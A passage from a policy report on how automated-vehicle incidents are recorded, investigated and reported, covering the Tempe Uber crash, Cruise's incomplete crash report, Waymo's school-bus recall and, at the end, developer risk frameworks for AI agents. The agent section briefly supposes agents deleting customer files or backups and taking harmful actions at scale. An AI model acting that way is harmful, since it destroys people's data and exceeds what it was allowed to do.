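The recorder keeps two kinds of data. It logs events with their times, such as the system switching on or off, leaving its operating limits, requesting a takeover or beginning an emergency stop. When triggered, it also saves a time series, which is a run of closely spaced measurements. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* gives a collision as an example of a trigger, and vehicle motion and sensor information as examples of the data saved.

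The event list matters most when control changes at the last moment. In the Tempe crash, the operator's hand on the wheel switched the system off 0.02 seconds before impact. A recorder that logged only who was in control at impact would have shown a human driver. Time-stamped events let an investigator see that the system had been driving until then. Chen and Hynd explain that in Britain this evidence could determine whether the company behind the system is liable instead of the user-in-charge.

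The length of the time series is critical. In spring 2026, the UN group working on recorders agreed to require camera images from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The final text adopted in June made further changes to the recording specifications. At Tempe, a 7-second window would have covered everything from the first radar detection to the impact. It would have missed the operator's longest look away, which lasted 26.5 seconds and came more than 20 minutes earlier on the same stretch of road, so an investigator with only that window could mistake her distraction for a single lapse.

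Investigators need the list of objects the software detected as well as camera images. According to Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (2026), a conference abstract from June, the visual record will probably consist mainly of camera images, partly because of the volume of data, and their resolution was still under debate. But an automated car may also perceive the road through radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Camera footage from Tempe would show an apparently empty road for more than three seconds after the radar had detected Herzberg. Encouragingly, the working group approved definitions for detected objects in February 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving*. However, neither Chen and Hynd's outline nor the summary of the guidance mentions the path the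 software predicted for each object, which was central to the failure at Tempe.

Lorries and buses pose a different problem because they barely slow when they hit a person. A 40-tonne lorry that strikes a 70 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h loses less than 0.1 km/h. A deceleration trigger sensitive enough to detect that would also respond to ordinary braking. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), a paper from the associations of vehicle makers and suppliers, argues that sudden deceleration is already too sensitive a trigger for data that the vehicle must keep for months. The associations prefer to rely on the system's detection of a collision, together with an optional signal from the airbag system or a new independent trigger. That is reasonable as long as the system detects the collision. If its sensors missed the person altogether, they may also miss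 the collision, and the independent trigger then matters most.

The February meeting also left open whether the storage must resist fire. Investigators should at least be able to read whatever data survives. The UN guidance calls for data that can be retrieved through an interface built to a public standard, whether it is stored in the vehicle or on a remote server. The draft that Sidley reviewed also required the data to be protected against tampering and the manufacturer to explain how to interpret it.

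A recorder of this kind was meant to supply only part of the evidence in the table. UN regulators agreed in 2022 that its main purpose was to monitor safety performance and identify when the system was in control, though others might use the data to settle liability. Exchanges with remote staff would need a separate log at the operator's end, and investigators have to get company records from the company.

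### The ethical black box

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states. They called it "ethical" because they thought nobody could be held properly accountable for a robot's actions without a way to discover why it acted.

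The proposal differs from the UN recorder mainly because it calls for continuous recording and covers every kind of machine. Continuous recording would have preserved a record of the operator's whole trip at Tempe. It would also help when harm develops gradually, as when an insulin pump slowly gives too much over six hours, because there is no collision to trigger a recording.

Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues returned to the idea in *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), with an imaginary accident in the home. A neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor while her care robot wanders about. The robot should have called for help when she stopped moving, but didn't. A black box could show whether the robot failed to detect her, detected her and misjudged the situation, or tried to call and got no connection. Each failure would need a different repair. The black box would help much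 less in explaining why she fell if the robot was in another room.

The team planned to stage accidents of this kind, with volunteers playing the victims, witnesses and investigators. Unlike in a real investigation, the organisers would know the true cause and could check whether the investigators find it. They could also give one team the full log and another a shortened version, which would show how much each kind of data helps. But a staged accident can't easily reproduce a company's reluctance to cooperate, or the months of management decisions that contributed to the Tempe crash.

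### When the log doesn't explain the decision

A complete log can still leave the cause unexplained. Investigators could explain much of Uber's failure because people had written the rules involved, such as the one-second pause, and an engineer can say what such a rule was for. The software's object labels are harder to explain. The log shows that the software began classifying Herzberg as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact, but it can't show what in the lidar data led to that label.

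Software that learns from examples usually stores what it has learned as millions or billions of numerical weights. With a record of all the weights and every intermediate calculation, an engineer could repeat a decision exactly and still not understand it. Some newer driving systems use one large network to turn camera images into a path for the car, and they may produce no labels for a recorder to store. Developers can train such a system to produce explanations of its decisions in words, but these are also outputs of the model and may not match what caused the steering.

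Investigators can test possible causes by replaying the recorded sensor data through the same version of the software. They first check that it makes the same mistake, then change one thing at a time. For the Tempe crash, they might remove the bicycle from the data, move Herzberg to a crosswalk, or brighten the scene. If the software recognises her whenever the bicycle is removed, and fails to recognise other people pushing bicycles, they have good evidence about the cause without interpreting the model's weights. Replay requires the raw sensor data and the exact software, so a recorder that keeps only compressed images and a list of objects isn't enough.

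Replay becomes less reliable once the software behaves differently than it did in the incident. If the car brakes in the replay, its sensors should see the road from a new position, but the recording contains only the original view. From that point investigators need a simulator, and the result depends on its assumptions about the sensors, the brakes and how the pedestrian would react.

Some questions need only arithmetic. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up at no more than 5 metres per second cubed, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to develop. The speed lost during the build-up is

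speed lost = ½ × build-up rate × time².

In the 1.2 seconds after the software recognised the emergency, that comes to ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or about 8 mph. The next table applies the same reasoning to other changes, using the recorded speeds and assuming the brakes respond at once.

| What changes | Estimated result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Impact at 39 mph |
| Braking starts 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's limits | Impact at about 35 mph |
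| Braking starts at the same moment but builds up four times as fast | Impact at about 23 mph |
| The software predicts at 2.6 seconds that she will cross, and brakes within Uber's limits | The car stops about 8 metres short |

On these estimates, removing the one-second pause alone would have achieved little, because braking force also built up slowly. Uber changed both after the crash, but correct prediction would have mattered far more. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) cites a police calculation that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to be clear of the car, which takes about half a second at a normal walking pace. The faster braking in the third row would have delayed the car by only about a quarter of a second.

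Both companies ran simulations for the investigation, and each company's results favoured it. Volvo tested 20 variations of Herzberg's movement and found that its own emergency braking would have avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The real car was also travelling at about 43 mph when the simulated braking began, which was the highest speed at which the system could detect pedestrians.

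Uber ran the September 2018 version of its software on the same scene. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. By then Uber had changed how the software tracked objects, predicted the movements of people crossing away from crosswalks, and braked in emergencies. A test of all the changes together can't show which were needed. It also shows only that the new version could avoid a crash Uber already knew about. In a more demanding test, somebody outside the company would choose hundreds of new scenes with people crossing in unexpected places.

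### Five places to look for a cause

Carl Macrae, who studies organisational safety at the University of Nottingham, reanalysed the crash using 48 public sources, including the NTSB's documents, Uber's safety reviews and press investigations. He sorted the causes into five sources of risk. The table gives an example of each from Tempe and the kind of evidence that reveals it.

| Source of risk | Example from Tempe | Where the evidence lies |
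|---|---|---|
| Structural: failures spread between connected parts | A changed label prevented a correct prediction, which left too little time to brake | The car's log |
| Organisational: supervision, expertise or safety management is weak | Uber had one operator per car and no dedicated safety manager | Company records |
| Technological: the machine has limits or flawed rules | The car would not brake hard just to reduce the severity of a crash | Design documents |
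| Epistemic: people or systems lack knowledge they need | Uber trained operators to watch for jaywalkers, but its software did not expect them to cross | Training records set against design documents |
| Cultural: shared values and habits create danger | Operators reportedly felt pressure to cover as many miles as possible | Interviews with staff |

The car's data directly record only part of what went wrong. An investigator who looked only at the log would recommend better tracking software, which Uber needed. But Macrae also found that Uber could put new software on public roads before it had passed a defined set of track tests, and that operators had no power to halt testing if they saw a danger. Better tracking software would not have fixed either problem.

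Macrae's categories overlap a lot. The one-second pause appears under three of the five, as something that let a small problem grow, something nobody told the operator about, and a setting that made the car less sensitive to hazards. The framework also does not show how to decide which cause mattered most. Macrae calls it provisional, and because he derived it from this crash, its good fit with the crash does not test it. Some of the evidence on culture comes from press interviews, which are harder to check than a log. The framework is still useful as a checklist, particularly for an investigator who has 39 minutes of excellent vehicle data and might otherwise look no further.

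### Privacy and trade secrets

Recordings like those used to explain the Tempe crash would be intrusive in a family car. Uber was filming an employee at work in its own vehicle, but a private owner might reasonably object to a camera that records every glance and conversation, and people on the pavement have not agreed to be recorded either. The rules for conventional crash recorders in the EUR-Lex text exclude the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. This protects privacy well but makes it hard to match one car's record with another's, which investigators must do to use a passing vehicle's data as evidence.

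A short recording window answers much of the privacy objection, because a car that constantly overwrites its images and keeps 14 seconds of them after a collision reveals little about its owner's life. For the longer record of attention, the car could store only the direction of the driver's gaze and discard the pictures. At Tempe, a gaze log would have shown the operator's habit of looking down, but not what she was looking at. The UN guidance compromises similarly on control status, letting people see on the car's display when the system switched on and off but restricting access to the exact times.

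Continuous recording of everything, as in the ethical black box, is harder to justify in private cars than in test fleets, robotaxis or hospital pumps, where the operator is an organisation that can notify staff and passengers. Bystander data pose the greatest privacy problem, because a fleet that had to keep its street footage in case someone else crashed would become a surveillance network. It would be better to require companies to preserve footage from a particular place and time once an investigator asks for it, although some would already have been overwritten.

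Companies also worry that wider recording would expose their designs, since competitors could learn a great deal from raw sensor data and a copy of the software. But investigators can examine both without publishing them. The NTSB's report gives the labels, timings and braking limits that explain the crash but includes none of Uber's source code. A manufacturer could keep a sealed copy of each software version and run replays under an investigator's supervision, with outside experts bound to secrecy.

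Secrecy is a more serious problem if only the manufacturer can interpret the evidence. Uber cooperated, supplying the playback of its own sensor data and simulating its own repair, but a less willing company could choose which scenes to replay. Trade secrets are therefore a good reason to limit who sees the software, but not to let the company that wrote it choose the tests.

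## Who investigates and reports incidents, and are the lessons applied?

When an automated vehicle harms someone, one body may investigate to prevent it from happening again, another may punish the company or order a repair, and a court may decide who pays. Aviation keeps safety investigation separate from enforcement and liability, while road transport often mixes them. Road regulators also depend heavily on what companies tell them, and Cruise left the worst part of a 2023 crash out of its report to the US regulator. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company changed its software to prevent this.

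### Learning, enforcement and liability

| Job | Question | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation to learn | What would prevent a repetition? | NTSB | Inspectors under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 |
| Enforcement | Who broke a rule, and what must they fix? | NHTSA, state regulators, prosecutors | The regulator for vehicles in use, police, prosecutors |
| Liability | Who pays for the harm? | Insurers and civil courts | Insurers and civil courts |

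In aviation, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, makes prevention the sole objective of an accident investigation and excludes blame and liability. The main reason is to encourage candour. Pilots will say as little as they can if they expect their statements to reach a prosecutor, and so will an airline if it expects its safety analysis to reach a claimant's lawyer.

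A safety investigation also has to explain more than a prosecution does. A prosecutor can make most of a case by proving that a test driver was looking at her phone. The NTSB had to ask why Uber had left one person to supervise the car alone, because replacing that driver would not have removed the danger.

Separating safety investigations from legal proceedings does not protect anyone from prosecution. French courts were still hearing the criminal case over Air France 447 in 2025, thirteen years after the BEA's final report. In the United States, the law bars the use of the NTSB's conclusions in civil claims for damages, but claimants can gather the same facts themselves.

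A body that only investigates cannot make anyone act. After the crash in Tempe, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require developers testing on public roads to submit safety self-assessments. Seven years later, NHTSA still relies on voluntary guidance. Unlike the NTSB, NHTSA can demand documents, fine companies and force a recall, which in the United States can mean a software update or a visit to a garage. But this means companies report problems to the agency that may punish them.

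### What American companies must report

NHTSA first issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in 2021. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to named companies and covers crashes on public roads in which the automation was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash.

| What happened | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
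|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Within five days | No report |
| Other damage, probably over $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Lesser damage, and the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
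| Lesser damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |
| A near miss or traffic offence without a crash | No report | No report |

The deadlines start when the company learns of the crash, from any source. A company can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for a late, incomplete or untruthful report, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

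Under the order, a vehicle counts as involved in a crash if its driving contributed, or allegedly contributed, to another vehicle's collision, even if it touched nothing itself. The crash near the Golden Gate Bridge, which Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out, could therefore be reportable.

Under the stricter earlier version, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day, report every crash of an automated driving system, and file each month even if they had nothing to report. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency often took several days to follow up one-day reports, and that most companies contacted it directly about noteworthy crashes anyway. In January 2026, for example, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report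 five days later (NHTSA, 2026). The longer deadline does little harm when a company is this prompt, but it gives a less open company more time to decide how to describe a crash.

In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, NHTSA considered fourteen comments and kept the order's requirements unchanged, but planned to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It expected about 9,600 reports a year, including updates. Without a permanent rule or another extension, the duty to report will end in April 2028.

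### Britain's inspectors and the UN's reporting duty

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 brings Britain closer to the aviation model. It provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce risk, not to establish blame or liability. A separate regulator for vehicles in use will monitor safety data and enforce compliance.

The inspectors have no authorised vehicles to investigate yet. In June 2026 the Department for Transport had not yet consulted on the details of authorisation, so nobody knows how quickly inspectors will get data from a company, or what will happen when inspectors and the regulator want the same evidence.

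Insurers also want that evidence. DAC Beachcroft's *Call for Evidence*, an insurance law firm's response to the government's questions about the wider framework, supports compulsory data sharing between manufacturers, operators, regulators and insurers. The firm wants the data to help settle claims and support learning after incidents. Whether using the same records for both purposes breaches the aviation principle depends on the type of record. A car stores its speed and position automatically, so sharing them with an insurer does not make the next log less complete. Interviews and a company's internal analysis depend on candour, so inspectors should protect them.

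DAC Beachcroft also suggests the Civil Aviation Authority as a model for regulating automated vehicles. The authority licenses and regulates aviation, but the separate Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates crashes. To follow this model, Britain would need both a regulator and a separate crash investigator for automated vehicles.

UN Regulation 185, if it enters into force, will make reporting a condition of approval. According to the Department for Transport, a safety management system must include monitoring and reporting on how the automated driving system performs in service. This goes further than a crash-reporting order, because a manufacturer has to look for problems in its fleet as well as record collisions. A car may crash outside the country that approved it, so reports will need to reach other governments too. SAE also pointed out a gap where a car stops successfully in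 an unsafe place.

### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a woman, stopped, and then dragged her as it pulled over. Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company's written report to NHTSA that day described the impact and omitted the dragging. The US Justice Department later treated the omission as a crime.

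Cruise staff also met several regulators by video call on 3 October. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, that it learned of the second movement from another government agency, and that it received the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise said it had shown the department the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had meant to rely on the video instead of describing what happened, that a poor internet connection had sometimes disrupted playback, and that the employees had not pointed out the dragging.

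| Date | Who acted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| November 2023 | Cruise | Recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behave after a collision |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | Penalty of $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | Penalty of $1.5 million and closer supervision for at least two years |
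| November 2024 | US Justice Department | Fine of $500,000, in an agreement in which Cruise admitted filing a false report |
| December 2024 | General Motors | Stopped funding the robotaxi business |

The three penalties total about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the penalties did. The crash and its aftermath were probably not the only reason the service ended, since General Motors also cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service.

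The fines punished Cruise for what it told officials. This was sensible because heavy penalties for concealment give a company a reason to disclose the details of a crash, whereas heavy penalties for the crash itself give it a reason to hide them. The California suspension was less clear-cut because the department cited both misrepresentation and unsafe vehicles. NHTSA's $1.5 million fine was only about 1% of the present maximum, which is a weak deterrent for a company with billions at stake.

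Cruise had video of the whole event, and its engineers could see what the car had done, so a better recorder would have made no difference. Regulators had no independent way to get the recording, and one learned of the dragging from a colleague in another agency.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo driving around such a bus. The case is a good test of whether lessons are applied, because nobody was hurt, Waymo found a cause within weeks, and the company could update its whole fleet remotely.

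| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo widely deploys a software release that changes how its cars predict other road users' behaviour |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then drives on |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue an urgent software change |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates every affected car |
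| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 driving systems |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo in Austin passes a bus after a remote assistant's wrong answer |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. The cars already had a feature to stop them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, and the new release changed the predictions that this feature relied on. A car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could then classify itself as being in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path. Neither the feature nor the new predictions were obviously dangerous alone, and Waymo had used the feature before without this result. The corrective update prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over clearing its path.

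Waymo had nothing to report under the standing order on crash reporting because there had been no collision. Waymo's own monitoring had detected the September event, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the federal investigation. Without the television footage, NHTSA might have heard about the problem only when Waymo decided to recall the software.

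Waymo then moved fairly quickly, deciding on the change 38 days after the first known event and finishing installation 18 days later. The formal recall came after the repair, which would be impossible with a faulty brake hose in a customer's car. By then Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, all from before the update was complete.

The remote assistant's mistake in Austin came eight weeks after Waymo finished the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Four human drivers passed the bus before the assistant answered, and another followed the Waymo past it.

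Changing the software's priorities would probably not have prevented this, because a person made the mistake. Waymo had fixed only one of at least two causes of the dangerous result. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board had considered how often human drivers pass school buses, and most of the offenders on that street in January were human. But the standard in Britain and at the UN is a careful and competent driver, who would have waited.

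The NTSB's findings are preliminary, as it was still investigating in November and has not yet published a probable cause. It named Waymo and the Austin school district as parties to the investigation and intends to issue recommendations.

**Did the repair work?** NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. The agency's new query covers 2,895 vehicles. The Austin district documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta documented another six. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

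Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is encouraging but incomplete evidence, because schools close for the summer and a citation requires someone to record the offence and act on it.

NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the update does not settle the matter either, because the period after it was much longer. If NHTSA had counted 12 incidents in the eight weeks before the update was complete, the rate would have been 1.5 a week. Another 14 in the roughly 35 school weeks since would have lowered the rate to 0.4 a week, and the update would look largely successful. Another 70 would have raised it to 2 a week. In both cases, most incidents would have come after the update. Bot Mutiny reports that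 NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

A recall query is a set of questions rather than a finding of failure, although it can lead to a new or wider recall. Waymo's record so far suggests that the company learns quickly about a fault it has diagnosed and more slowly about the overall hazard.

In two other recalls in 2026, Waymo took the more cautious step of restricting when and where its cars could drive. In June, it recalled 3,871 driving systems because cars could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, mentions several incidents in which cars had driven past ramp closures. Waymo had no final repair, so it restricted freeway driving in the meantime, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle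 to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). In the April recall, it had tightened its weather limits because cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. Such restrictions protect people even if the engineers have misunderstood the cause. For school buses, the equivalent would have been to keep cars off bus routes at the start and end of the school day, which would have reduced the service considerably.

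### How good are the crash reports?

The American crash reports are useful for alerting NHTSA to individual crashes but not for judging which system is safer. NHTSA calls the order an early-warning mechanism and does not intend it to support like-for-like comparisons. Outsiders use the reports to compare systems anyway, because the United States has no other public national record of these crashes.

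The missing mileage is the biggest problem. Without it, readers can't tell whether a company with 50 reported crashes is reckless or just drives a lot. NHTSA declined in May to add mileage, saying that it would change the order's focus and increase the work, and that investigators can ask for mileage when they need it. That works for investigators, but it doesn't help a city deciding whether to welcome a robotaxi company, or a researcher trying to repeat Teoh and colleagues' work on Waymo.

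Redaction hides much of the rest. A company may claim confidentiality for three items: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within its operating limits, and the written description of the crash. Consumer Reports accepts that trade secrets need protection but argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely count as confidential. NHTSA replied that federal law prevents it from sharing such information, even with state governments. A state official who licenses robotaxis may therefore be unable to read NHTSA's full description of a crash on the state's roads.

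Some companies also learn of their crashes later than others. A robotaxi operator monitors its fleet constantly, but a carmaker may not know that a customer has crashed. Consumer Reports cites the NTSB's investigation of two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a hands-off Level 2 system. Ford learned of one crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the other after a month, when the investigators contacted the company. Ford collected data from its cars but had not designed the system to send crash data. Consumer Reports proposes requiring any company that can monitor its vehicles to identify and report incidents. NHTSA kept its definition, noting that it covers information from any source, but this does not help when a company receives no information.

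The thresholds also make simple counts of reports misleading. A robotaxi that scrapes a bollard leads to a report, but a Level 2 car that has to be towed after a crash may not. The 2025 changes made fewer crashes reportable, so reports could fall after June 2025 even if safety did not improve. NHTSA also says that in earlier years some companies classed driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse.

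NHTSA rejected calls for independent verification of companies' reports because checking each report would delay it. Instead, it compares the reports with police records, news coverage and complaints. The comparison would probably reveal a serious crash that a company failed to report, but it is less likely to reveal a missing detail that only the company's cameras recorded, as in the Cruise case.

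### The industry's case for lighter reporting

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and autonomous vehicle developers, objects to continuing the order in its current form. It argues that NHTSA underestimates the work because companies have to review every crash they hear about to find the few they must report. From 2018 to 2022, manufacturers submitted an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year under NHTSA's older reporting rules. Level 2 steering assistance was available in roughly half of new vehicles by the 2025 model year, so the work will grow.

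The complaint is fair, but the cost looks modest. NHTSA estimates 19,208 hours of work a year, costing about $2.4 million. If companies also spent two hours on each of 18,000 notices, at the same labour rate, that would add $4.5 million. The total of about $7 million is less than 50 cents for each of the 15.7 million vehicles sold for the 2025 model year. Even if the cost were several times higher, it would still be small compared with the value of finding one widespread defect early.

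The alliance makes four specific requests:

- **Drop Level 2 systems from the order.** NHTSA answers that these reports have informed numerous investigations. The change would also reward a company for classing an ambitious system as Level 2.
- **Exclude crashes with minor damage.** This is the most reasonable request. A small knock to a car covered in sensors can easily cost more than $1,000, so the threshold catches more than NHTSA probably intended.
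- **Count only crashes within 5 seconds of the automation being on, instead of 30.** The shorter window matches the UN rule for driver assistance. But drivers often need longer than that to recover after a handover, so a 5-second rule would miss many of the crashes that a bad one causes.
- **Allow five business days instead of five calendar days.** A weekend's delay would rarely matter, although evidence can disappear in that time.

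The alliance also distrusts the reports because the data lack context without vehicle numbers or miles travelled, but this is at least as good a reason to collect the mileage.

### Do the lessons reach other companies?

A recall binds only the company whose product has the defect. When Cruise changed what its cars do after a collision, no rule required its competitors to check whether their own cars might pull over with someone underneath. Waymo's public report on the school-bus fault is clear enough for another developer to design a test from it, but only if someone there reads it. The redacted crash reports contain much less useful information.

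NHTSA can also address the whole industry. In July 2026 its head told self-driving companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, as Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reported. A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) described plans for federal requirements on how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. Such requirements would oblige every company to prevent mistakes that one company had made, but they take years to write, and new kinds of mistake will appear in the meantime.

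A shared database could work faster, and several groups want one for different reasons. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation would support a national repository run by NHTSA if states and cities could no longer demand separate reports. NHTSA also wants to replace what it calls a patchwork of state rules, and will consider publishing its data in a more useful form. A single format would help everyone, but if the data were still redacted as they are today and lacked mileage, states would give up their own sources and gain little. In Britain, DAC Beachcroft proposes that the public register of authorised vehicles include each vehicle's incident record and compliance history.

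These proposals mostly concern events that have already done damage. Aviation also collects reports of near misses. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots, controllers and other aviation staff since 1976. It removes names before sharing the lessons, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. NASA can credibly promise confidentiality because it does not regulate airlines.

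If a similar system for automated vehicles had required Waymo to send a short, anonymous account of the 22 September school-bus event to a shared database, other developers could have tested their own software before NHTSA opened its investigation. NHTSA rejected near-miss reporting in May because of the burden. That is a good reason not to require a report of every hard brake, since a large fleet would produce thousands, but a weak reason not to require reports of a short list of serious events, such as passing a stopped school bus or entering a closed road.

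But the aviation scheme would need to change for driverless cars. Pilots report partly to protect themselves, whereas a driverless car has nobody on board with that motive, and its operator may not want to help a competitor. Anonymity is also hard to maintain when one company runs most of the robotaxis in a city. Reporting would therefore have to be compulsory, and the reports would have to go to a body that cannot fine the company for what they contain. NHTSA would still need powers to punish a false report or order a recall.

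## Do the same barriers arise with AI agents that act through software?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works towards a goal by choosing steps and carrying them out with software tools such as a web browser or an email account. All three barriers arise with agents. Developers largely decide how much risk to accept. Handover is easier in one respect, because an agent can usually wait for a person's answer, but many people let agents act without checking each step. Outside investigators have so far depended mostly on what developers agree to show them.

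An agent asked to remove duplicate customers from a company's database might write a program to compare the records, test it, and delete 4,000 entries. An hour later, the same agent might plan a holiday. It is hard to write a safety case for a general agent because it has no single context of use. Its developer can't list operating limits as a carmaker can for automated driving, such as motorways, dry weather and speeds up to 130 km/h, although the company using the agent can restrict which accounts and tools it can access.

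Thousands of copies of an agent can also run at once. If they take 10 million actions a day and one in 100,000 is harmful (invented figures), they do harm 100 times a day. Some of that harm will be hard to notice, because a stolen file is still in its folder and nobody may miss a deleted backup until they need it. Crash rates work for cars because crashes are fairly easy to notice and a mile is a reasonable unit of exposure. An agent's actions range from reading a calendar to paying an invoice, so a rate of harm per action is much less informative.

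### Who accepts the risk of a new model?

The leading developers Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntary frameworks for severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The frameworks are not designed for everyday risks, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, still current in early December, with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025.

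| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | Internal experts, who write a risk report every three to six months | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders |
| Who accepts it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, which can reject the group's advice |
| What the board does | Receives the decision afterwards, and must approve it in one special case | Oversees decisions through a safety committee |
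| Evidence | Tests of the model, its safeguards, the remaining risk and the benefits | Reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards |
| Test | Do the benefits justify the risks? | Do the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks? |

Like the duty holder system in British military aviation, Anthropic's arrangement names the people who accept the risk. But those people also run the business that earns money from the model. Anthropic requires outside review in only two cases. The first is when a model can automate or sharply accelerate AI research and the public report leaves out important information. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who can appoint some of the company's directors, asks for a review.

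The special case in the table concerns competition. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development. Suppose four companies' models create a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe and a fifth company's model raises it to 1.1%. Each company can call its own contribution small, but the public still faces the full 1.1%. A robotaxi company could not win approval under the careful and competent driver standard by showing that its rivals' cars were just as dangerous. If an argument based on competitors' risks plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic's board and the trust must both approve the risk report.

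GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, considers it better in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the risk reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for models whose capability is rated High, and during development as well for those rated Critical. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first Critical rating, for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was already replacing the framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer fitted its systems. By early December, the company appeared not to have published the new version.

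Later in September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a certain kind of training run on their most advanced models. This would move the decision about risk from release to training, which makes sense because an agent can do harm while its developer is still testing it, as Uber's car did in Tempe. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration. It doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

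The EU AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring. For "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the provider must judge that the residual risk is acceptable. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. Under a code of practice that both Anthropic and OpenAI signed, these developers are expected to set their own criteria for accepting those risks and to go ahead with a model only if it meets them.

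California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but does not limit how much risk a model may pose. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. These laws mostly require developers to keep their own commitments, so a company can make compliance easier by committing to less.

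A developer can also decide not to accept a risk. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic said on 30 November 2026 it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Under its own policy, the company can also decide when to resume.

### How carefully do people approve an agent's actions?

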